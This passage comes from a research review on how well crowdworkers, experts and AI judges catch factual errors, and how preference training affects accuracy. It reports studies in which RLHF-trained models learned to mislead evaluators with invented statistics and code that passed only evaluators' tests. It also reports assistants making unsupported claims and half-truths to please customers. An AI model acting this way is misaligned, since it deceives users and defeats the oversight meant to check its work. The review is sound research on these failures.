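Even if every crowdworker mark was correct, the crowdworkers caught at most about 57% of the erroneous cautious answers, 21% of the ordinary ones and 9% of the assertive ones. These upper limits are for the combined verdict of about four annotators, which can miss an error that only one of them noticed. If four annotators each caught 30% of erroneous answers independently, their combined verdict would catch about 22%, counting ties as half. A single annotator might therefore catch close to 29% of erroneous ordinary answers, which is the detection threshold in the previous section's example. For assertive answers, the same calculation gives a single annotator at most about 19%.

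The instructions told the error checkers to use Wikipedia or Google, but their pay of £0.60 per pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for every kind of error.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Raters may have rewarded the tone, or better answers may have sounded more assertive. Either way, a reward model fitted to such scores could learn to reward assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in other ways.

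The study is limited by its use of general crowdworkers and 2023 models, and by the authors serving as their own experts. The 300 reference answers covered five writing styles, so each expert error rate probably rests on about 60 answers, of which only 6 to 15 contained errors. That sample is too small to show that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but it is enough to show that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, since they found errors in 2.2% of them and the experts found errors in 24.6%.

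### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Labellers may also fail to notice when someone reverses their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare 20 pairs of answers each. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, and participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

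This suggests that a plausible written justification is weak evidence that the labeller checked anything. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because real labelling platforms don't swap the answers, and the second page gave participants no chance to compare the two again. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

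Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges by calmly telling each one that it had chosen the other answer. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Each judge's original reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed this reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six judges still rejected the false claim almost every time.

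Direct pressure changed verdicts far more often. When the experimenter said the other answer was much better and asked the judge to look again, the median judge changed its verdict in 91.4% of trials. An ordinary labelling program asks for a verdict only once, so this weakness matters mainly where a judge also receives someone else's opinion.

To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu trained them on 160,800 human comparisons with some labels swapped at random. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping an estimated 16.3% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it took 32.6%. The share of test pairs ranked correctly barely changed. In the smaller model, swapping 10% of labels lowered this share by 0.9 percentage points, and it was still above 61% when 30% were swapped.

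The Bradley-Terry model explains why the ranking survives. If labellers prefer an answer with probability $p$, and a random fraction $s$ of labels is swapped, the answer wins in the data with probability

$$p'=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p)$$

Suppose $p$ is 95%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. Randomly swapping 16.3% of labels lowers the probability to 80% and the gap to 1.4, but the same answer still has the higher reward. Random swaps shrink the gap without reversing it as long as $s$ is below one half.

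Halving every reward gap has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, so a developer could partly compensate by lowering $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ would not correct labels that consistently favour assertive answers that contain errors.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs they fall on. In another test, Wu found that swapping the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The first result is more worrying for accuracy because subtle factual errors probably produce many close comparisons, although Wu didn't sort the pairs by factual content. Even with half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the smaller reward model tended to rank longer answers higher.

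Developers can miss label errors on this scale. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people discovered only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

### When experts disagree

Hiring experts as annotators works only if they share a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a detailed rubric, then rated each answer separately on eight factors, including correctness, defined as agreement with clinical evidence.

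The raters' correctness scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.20, so only about a fifth of the variation reflected differences between the answers. Averaging all three ratings raised the figure to 0.43, just above the conventional 0.40 boundary between poor and fair reliability. The raters disagreed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

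Much of this disagreement came from raters consistently applying different rules. When rating how clearly an answer stated the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another psychiatrist thought that recommending professional help was enough, so an average of their scores reflects neither rule.

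Three psychiatrists are a very small sample. The intraclass correlation tends to fall when all the answers are of similar quality, because there is less real difference to detect. Psychiatrists who disagree about good advice for a suicidal person could still agree about simple facts, such as a date of birth. The result matters most for subjects where correctness involves professional judgement, because the choice of experts then affects the labels.

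### Giving annotators time, critiques and evidence

Even experienced annotators with ample time can miss errors that AI models catch. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested how well contractors who also labelled data for ChatGPT could find bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted into computer code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. ChatGPT and a specialised model called CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs than they did. The reviewers tended to write shorter reviews, and some lacked the specialist knowledge that the task needed.

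The earlier paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that a model's written critiques could help people find flaws in its own answers. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. Better answers have fewer flaws, but this also leaves labellers with fewer visible flaws to use when comparing answers.

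OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using bugs that contractors had inserted into code and described. The contractors knew where each bug was, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse, and suspected that this was because people agreed less about which critiques were better when they had no known bug to look for.

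Both models caught more bugs than the contractors did, but they also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own critiques but were no more thorough. Longer critiques generally caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training labels.

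They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

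The gap between 24% and 6% doesn't isolate the benefit of the critiques, because the first group contained only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to accept false complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the revised labels, and they warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how accurately human raters and an AI model fact-checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. It compared each verdict with a reference label from skilled human raters. Ordinary Prolific raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five was right 80.6% of the time. A model trained to search the web and check each claim was right 87.7% of the time.

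The model judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority verdict for these sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the human raters could also see the model's search results and quoted evidence, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

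This is a strong result for reducing human labour, since people rated only 15% of the sentences and accuracy was higher than with either people or the model alone. But the model must have been wrong on about 125 of the sentences that no person reviewed, which is roughly three quarters of the mistakes left in the best combined system.

The form of help also affected accuracy. On the difficult sentences, individual raters without help were right 71.3% of the time when the model's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. With search results and quotations but no verdict, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but when it was wrong, raters were significantly less accurate than those without help. Overall, only the evidence without a verdict significantly improved accuracy.

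Even this benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with raters from the same pool, unaided raters were individually right 82.7% of the time on the full set, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the model's complete output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. The higher unaided accuracy may also be partly due to extra care, since raters across that round completed 13 sentences an hour, compared with about 25 in the first round.

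### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model doesn't look anything up, so it can detect a false claim only from what it learned in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests this with factuality problems that each have one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model passes a problem if it gives the accurate answer the highest score, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. A model that ranked the accurate answer above each inaccurate one 80% of the time would pass only 51% of the problems, if the three comparisons were independent. The same model would therefore score lower here than on a test that uses pairs of answers.

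The test's developers collected ordinary answers, along with others from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The developers discarded about 30% of the sets because the two models disagreed. This probably removed many mislabelled examples, but also some difficult ones, and an error that both models missed could still be in the answer labelled as accurate.

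The final set combines 213 problems with naturally occurring errors and 269 with deliberate ones. Reward models did worse on the natural errors, so a test made entirely of deliberate errors would overstate how well they detect the mistakes models actually make. CriticGPT's results on inserted bugs may also overstate its performance for this reason, although contractors tried to make those bugs hard to find.

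Scores on *RewardBench 2* are not always directly comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for AI judges, uses 100 problems from each of five parts of the benchmark to improve the guidance and tests it on the rest, so its scores cover fewer problems than scores on the full benchmark.

A reward model's score can also depend on style that has no connection to accuracy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a specific answer said that exercise reduces fat around the organs and lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version said only that exercise helps with weight and improves well-being. For 100 pairs per feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with the majority verdict of three people.

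The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% of those that tested the use of lists. Across all features, the models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time. The AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time. All three judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

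These results show one way that labels from models can distort factual accuracy, though they do not measure the detection of factual errors. Vague answers, like short ones, can have higher factual precision while teaching readers less. Human labellers in this experiment mostly did not favour vague answers, which is an advantage over the reward models.

The bias seems to come partly from human labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Even this small preference can teach a reward model to treat jargon as a sign of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the biased answer lost, which reduced the average share of verdicts that conflicted with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

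An AI judge can use a search tool, unlike an ordinary reward model. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges on pairs of long factual answers and found that a fact-checking tool improved every judge's agreement with the reference labels. With the tool, the judges also agreed with those labels more often than human annotators did. But changing the prompt and the way its reply was read raised GPT-4o's agreement from 63% to 78% without any tool. A single agreement figure for GPT-4o therefore means little unless the study also describes the prompt.

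### How closely automatic claim checkers agree with people

Checking a single claim is a better-defined task than judging a whole answer, but people sometimes disagree on these verdicts too. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 49 claims from AI search answers and agreed on 87.8% of them. AI judges matched one annotator's verdicts on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims, so the best judge agreed with that annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other.

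The judges erred in different directions. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported, which the study attributes to a stricter rule about overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed least with both annotators and tended to be too lenient. If judges provide the training labels, a strict one may teach a policy to hedge or omit true claims, while a lenient one marks false claims as supported.

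The sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini-3 Flash had called supported and unsupported. Real answers usually contain many more true claims than false ones, which makes a verdict of "unsupported" less trustworthy. Suppose a checker judges 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and is right about 90% of both the true and the false ones. It flags 90 false claims but also 90 true ones, so half of the claims it flags are true, even though its overall accuracy is 90%.

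Some checkers agree much more closely with people on narrower tasks. For *CAAFC* (2026), an automated fact-checking system, three postgraduate volunteers compared two pieces of evidence for each claim and used the stronger one to decide whether the claim was true. The comparison counted only claims on which all the language models tested gave the same verdict. That verdict matched the human majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because nobody had to search for the evidence, the result shows that models can judge evidence much as people do, but not how often they find the right evidence.

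Tests that supply a source document also leave out the search for evidence. *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a checker for LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against a given document. The checker splits each claim into parts and has more than one independent model assess each part. It was frozen before testing and run only once on each test claim, so it couldn't be tuned to the results. The paper reports that it matches the best published checkers, but the leaderboard tests faithfulness to the document rather than factual accuracy.

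The choice of labels can also affect measured agreement between annotators. *MUCH* dropped a "neutral" label because it had caused most of the disagreement, leaving only "correct" and "incorrect". Its instructions also told annotators to count a refusal to answer as correct, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

### Detection rates side by side

Very few of these studies report a detection rate in the strict sense. The table gives the closest available figures.

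| Labeller | Material | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, combined verdict | Ordinary answers | Caught at most about 21% of erroneous answers | Hosking and colleagues |
| Crowdworkers, combined verdict | Assertive answers | Caught at most about 9% of erroneous answers | Hosking and colleagues |
| Individual raters | Sentences from Gemini | 75.1% accuracy | Jain and colleagues |
| Majority of raters | The same sentences | 80.6% accuracy | Jain and colleagues |
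| Individual raters with practice | The same sentences | 82.7% accuracy | Jain and colleagues |
| AI with web search | The same sentences | 87.7% accuracy | Jain and colleagues |
| AI, with people and evidence for uncertain cases | The same sentences | 91.3% accuracy | Jain and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with two different prompts | Pairs of long factual answers | 63% and 78% agreement with reference labels | *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
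| Several AI judges | Claims from AI search answers | 80.4% to 90.2% agreement with one annotator | *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* |

The five results for Gemini sentences are comparable because they use the same sentences and reference labels, though the practised raters worked later. The two figures for crowdworkers are comparable with each other, as are the two for GPT-4o. Comparing results across these groups would be misleading. A whole answer counts as wrong if it contains a single error, so labellers have more to check than in one sentence. When the task is to compare two answers, guessing gives the right result 50% of the time.

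The accuracy figures also can't be used as the detection rate $d$ in the previous section. A checker with 87.7% accuracy must catch at least 59% of the false sentences in a test where 30% of sentences are false, but could catch as few as 18% of them if only 15% are false.

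## Experiments that train on human preferences and measure accuracy

Labellers who detect few errors may still choose the accurate answer more often than not, and they can judge some useful habits, such as admitting ignorance, without looking anything up. Low detection rates therefore don't show whether preference training makes a model less accurate. To test this directly, researchers train a model on human preferences and measure its accuracy before and after. In OpenAI's first large experiment of this kind, in 2022, truthfulness improved. In later experiments on smaller models, training led to lower accuracy, more convincing errors or more misleading claims.

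### OpenAI's early results

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model learned from several hundred thousand comparisons. Reinforcement learning against that reward model produced InstructGPT.

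InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by counting made-up information in tasks such as summarising. The rate fell from 41% to 21%. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the models as more truthful than GPT-3. The results that OpenAI published there include the intermediate SFT model, which changes the picture:

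| Model | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | Answers with made-up information (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22.4% | 41.4% |
| After SFT | 20.6% | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT, after RLHF | 41.3% | 17.2% |

On TruthfulQA, SFT achieved nothing and RLHF doubled the score. On made-up information, SFT removed about four fifths of the problem and RLHF then brought some of it back, more than doubling the SFT model's rate. A comparison of only the first and last rows would credit RLHF with an improvement in faithfulness that came from SFT. (The 17.2% differs from the 21% in the paper, perhaps because the paper's figure pools three sizes of model.)

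The contractors' instructions may explain part of the pattern. Contractors prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A summary with an invented but useful-looking detail could therefore be preferred during training and count as a failure afterwards. Length may also matter, because a short answer has fewer places for invented details. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or broken answers.

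OpenAI selected the contractors, who were not professional fact-checkers, mainly for their handling of sensitive content and their agreement with researchers' rankings. The published excerpt of the evaluation instructions defines a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead, but it contains no instruction to look anything up. Contractors could check summaries without an outside source because the prompt contained the original text. RLHF still raised the rate of made-up information on such tasks, so access to the evidence is not enough to prevent this if the instructions prioritize something else over accuracy.

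InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA looks fairly solid. The benchmark includes questions selected because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the gain was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the remaining questions. All the models also saw six sample questions with answers, so GPT-3 had some guidance about the format. However, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It is also unclear whether people or models rated the answers, because the paper's main text attributes the ratings to people while its appendix attributes them to specially trained models.

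InstructGPT also learned to hedge. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts believe" the sock helps the brain leave its altered state, offered other theories, and added that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the hedging partly to their instructions, which told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty. They thought the model accepted the false premise because the training data had too few questions with false premises.

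*WebGPT* (2021), another early OpenAI paper, trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, based on contractors' demonstrations and comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues suggested combining this approach with their own method to improve truthfulness. A browser gives the model access to new facts, so the accuracy of such a system can't be attributed to the preference labels alone.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI took this as a sign that RLHF does not substantially change the model's capability. Individual scores moved in both directions, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a US chemistry olympiad exam and falling from 72.5% to 66.2% on Advanced Placement art history. Many of these exams test reasoning or reading as much as factual recall. They also all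 list the right answer among the options, so the result is weak evidence about false claims in free text.

### Lower truthfulness in small open models

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2024 and found the opposite result on TruthfulQA. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers, then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

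Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This is probably a relative change, because Li and colleagues report their result on a test of ethics that way. On that test, the average rate of missed wrongdoing fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. They describe this as a 31% improvement, which matches the average drop of about 17.5 percentage points divided by the starting rate. If the TruthfulQA figure is also relative, a model that began at 40% would end at 30%. Models this small may have started close to the accuracy of guessing, which would have limited the decrease, and Li and colleagues call it slight in a figure caption.

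SFT caused most of the fall, but human preferences may have contributed, because the SFT stage imitated the answers that people had preferred. It did not compare them with the rejected answers. Li and colleagues' results on toxic language suggest why that matters. By an automatic measure, 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers therefore taught the models some toxicity, and training on the pairs then reduced it. The same could happen with factual errors. People may be right to prefer an answer with two errors to one with five, but a model that imitates the preferred answer still learns from a text with two errors. The experiment didn't count factual errors in the training answers, so this remains a guess.

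A second possible cause is that the models became more willing to agree with users. After PPO or DPO, they agreed with more than 80% of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the helpfulness data. The same tendency might well affect answers to questions about popular misconceptions, although multiple-choice questions include no user opinion for the model to agree with.

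The authors expect larger models to show similar trends, but they base this on earlier research into trustworthiness and did not test it.

### Wrong answers that convince more people

Training may also lower labellers' detection rate (see the section on theory). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

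For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with two different reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgments, made without a time limit, of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers to their own prompts.

No large set of human verdicts existed for programming, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward after seeing that their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Because the reward is a stand-in for human verdicts, the programming result shows the effect of a reward that resembles hurried human checking.

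People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The question-answering evaluators were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question. The programming evaluators were 10 students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Approval of all outputs | Approval of wrong outputs | Evaluators' error rate |
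|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | up 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators caught 59.0% of wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward and 34.9% afterwards. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

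The figures also show which outputs gained the extra approval. Let $A_w$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and $A_r$ the share that are right and approved. The approval rate is $A_r+A_w$. The error rate is $A_w$ plus the share that are right but rejected. If correctness stays constant, adding the two changes cancels out $A_r$ and leaves

$$\Delta A_w=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta\text{approval}+\Delta\text{error rate})$$

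For the general reward, this gives 8.4 points, so wrong answers account for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. For programming, they account for all of the rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8 points. These numbers are approximate because of the small rises in correctness. A developer who relied on the evaluators would have seen progress in all three cases.

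The trained models' wrong answers had fewer obvious flaws. Before training, an argument might defend one option at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and used invented statistics or selected quotations that evaluators found persuasive. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

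Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators became less accurate, depending on the case, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Real people also approved more of the trained model's wrong answers, so the model hadn't merely found a quirk in the reward model.

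The most informative comparison replaced the original, flawed rewards with ones based on true correctness. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. Since the optimisation method was the same, this suggests that the difference came from what was rewarded. However, the new question-answering reward ignored the quality of the model's arguments, which were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, so part of the smaller rise in false approvals came from worse explanations. The programming result is clearer evidence because evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

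The time limits make the question-answering result less general. Most people need around a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so in three minutes evaluators could only search for relevant lines. Paid labellers often work under similar pressure, but a user who knows the subject, or an expert with an hour, might not lose as much accuracy. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with different abilities as a limitation. They also asked evaluators only whether an output was correct, and more detailed feedback might be more reliable.

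### Satisfied users and misleading claims

Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, while *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model made claims that its own information didn't support. "Bullshit" is philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to its truth.

Liang and colleagues' main test was a virtual shop with 1,200 scenarios. A customer who saw only the prices of three products asked an AI assistant for a particular feature. The assistant had a list of product features, which showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or had no entry for it. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction.

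| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose at the same time. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating of 5, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase.

They also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it directly, in multiple-choice form, whether a statement was true, and took the probability $p$ it assigned to "true" as its belief. They compared this with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using the measure

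$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A score near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, or reverse them consistently as a systematic liar's would. A score near 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the score by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still identify the facts but had become less committed to reporting them. If so, a multiple-choice test could miss the damage entirely.

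Some of the misleading text contained no false statements. For example, an assistant may say that a fund has historically shown strong returns and leave out its high risk. A factual precision score would count that claim as correct. In the shop, such half-truths, known as paltering, rose by 57.8% and unsupported claims by 55.6%. Paltering also did more harm to customers' decisions after training. In a regression, the associated loss of benefit to the customer grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale.

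The counts of paltering and similar habits are less reliable than the results for claims about product features, because for the product claims Liang and colleagues knew what information the assistant had. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, counted the habits and matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases. But the human annotators barely agreed with one another on the same task, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

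The shop is also a severe test, because the reward came from immediate satisfaction and customers could not check the products. On BullshitEval, a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistant roles, the same misleading behaviors increased by only about 8 to 10%. On political questions, they increased by 4 to 10%.

The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which also tested a remedy. Before rating an answer, evaluators see a simulation of what happens next, such as how the purchase turns out. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this method gave users better outcomes than ratings based on first impressions, and satisfaction stayed high. A simulated outcome helps only if it is realistic, and the authors acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences.

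### Why the results conflict

The term "human feedback" covers quite different instructions to labellers. OpenAI's contractors considered truthfulness as well as helpfulness and were told to reward humility. The Anthropic conversations reflect general helpfulness and harmlessness, and the virtual shop rewarded only satisfaction. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF, because raters penalise admissions of ignorance and truth is not part of the reward. The essay is a philosophical argument and includes no training experiment. It describes the virtual shop well, but InstructGPT is a counterexample to the general claim, because its labellers rewarded humility and the model hedged too much. The problem therefore depends on which preferences developers collect, although the preference for assertive answers described in the previous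 section suggests that labellers tend to favour confidence unless instructed otherwise.

Access to evidence also varied. The shop's customers saw only a price, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the right passage but no time to read it. In both cases, the model could easily produce convincing falsehoods that were hard for people to detect. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which labellers are more likely to recognise, so a model's score on it can improve even if the model makes more errors about unfamiliar texts or products.

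Researchers also disagree about which stage causes the harm. SFT caused most of it in Li and colleagues' experiment, but produced InstructGPT's largest gain in faithfulness. Contractors wrote most of OpenAI's SFT examples, while a language model generated the conversations that Li and colleagues used. Lin, Gao and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, found causes of false claims in both SFT and reinforcement learning, including SFT on facts unfamiliar to the model. They observed that models often state more false facts after the conventional process than before it. A study that measures accuracy only before and after the whole process can't show which stage to fix.

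The type of test matters even within one benchmark. OpenAI scored free-form answers to TruthfulQA, while Li and colleagues scored choices from a list. A model can improve on free-form answers by learning to reject a false premise or answer cautiously, but neither skill helps it pick an option. Liang and colleagues show that a model can also still pick the right option while making a different claim to the customer. GPT-4's steady exam average is compatible with either change.

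Model size could explain part of the disagreement. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, while the experiments by Li, Wen and Liang and their colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion. The smallest InstructGPT model was also the only one in its family that didn't become more truthful. But the experiments also differed in data and instructions, so the effect of size can't be isolated. Liang and colleagues tested larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, but only to see how prompts affected them, and didn't compare them before and after RLHF. All of the models in these experiments are also far weaker than those of 2026. A more capable model might have less need to invent evidence, or might invent evidence that is harder to expose.

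### What the experiments can show about the amount of feedback

These experiments compare a model without preference training to one trained on the full set of human labels. None of them trained the same model on different numbers of labels, such as 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000, so they cannot show how accuracy would change if a developer halved the labels.

Wen and colleagues' two reward models differed in more than the amount of human feedback, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of quantity. The general model used about four and a half times as many human judgements as the other, and approval of wrong answers rose by almost the same amount with both (23.5 points, compared with 24.1). The larger set consisted of casual votes on all kinds of prompts, and the smaller one of untimed verdicts on the task itself. Because quantity, care and subject all changed together, the similar results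 could reflect effects that cancelled out.

Their programming experiment comes closer because it varied the tests a program had to pass to earn its reward, using either two easy tests or the full set of about 34. There was no learned reward model, so a shortage of labels could not have caused the failure under the easy tests. Rewarding more programs with the same two tests would have missed the same kinds of errors, while using the full set improved correctness and misled evaluators less. The equivalent for factual answers would be to check more of the claims in each of two answers before choosing between them.

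Extra labels could still help if they cover questions that the existing ones miss. Ouyang and colleagues believed that collecting difficult examples could greatly reduce InstructGPT's acceptance of false premises. This supports gathering more human feedback specifically on questions with false premises, because 30,000 more rankings of ordinary prompts might include very few of them.

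## Experiments that replace some or all human labels with AI labels

The most direct way to test what human labels contribute is to replace them with AI labels and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Researchers at Google did this in 2023, and human evaluators liked the resulting models about as much as models trained on human labels. It is much less certain that the models were equally accurate, because the experiment mainly measured preference. Later projects have tried to keep a small share of the human labels and use them where they help most.
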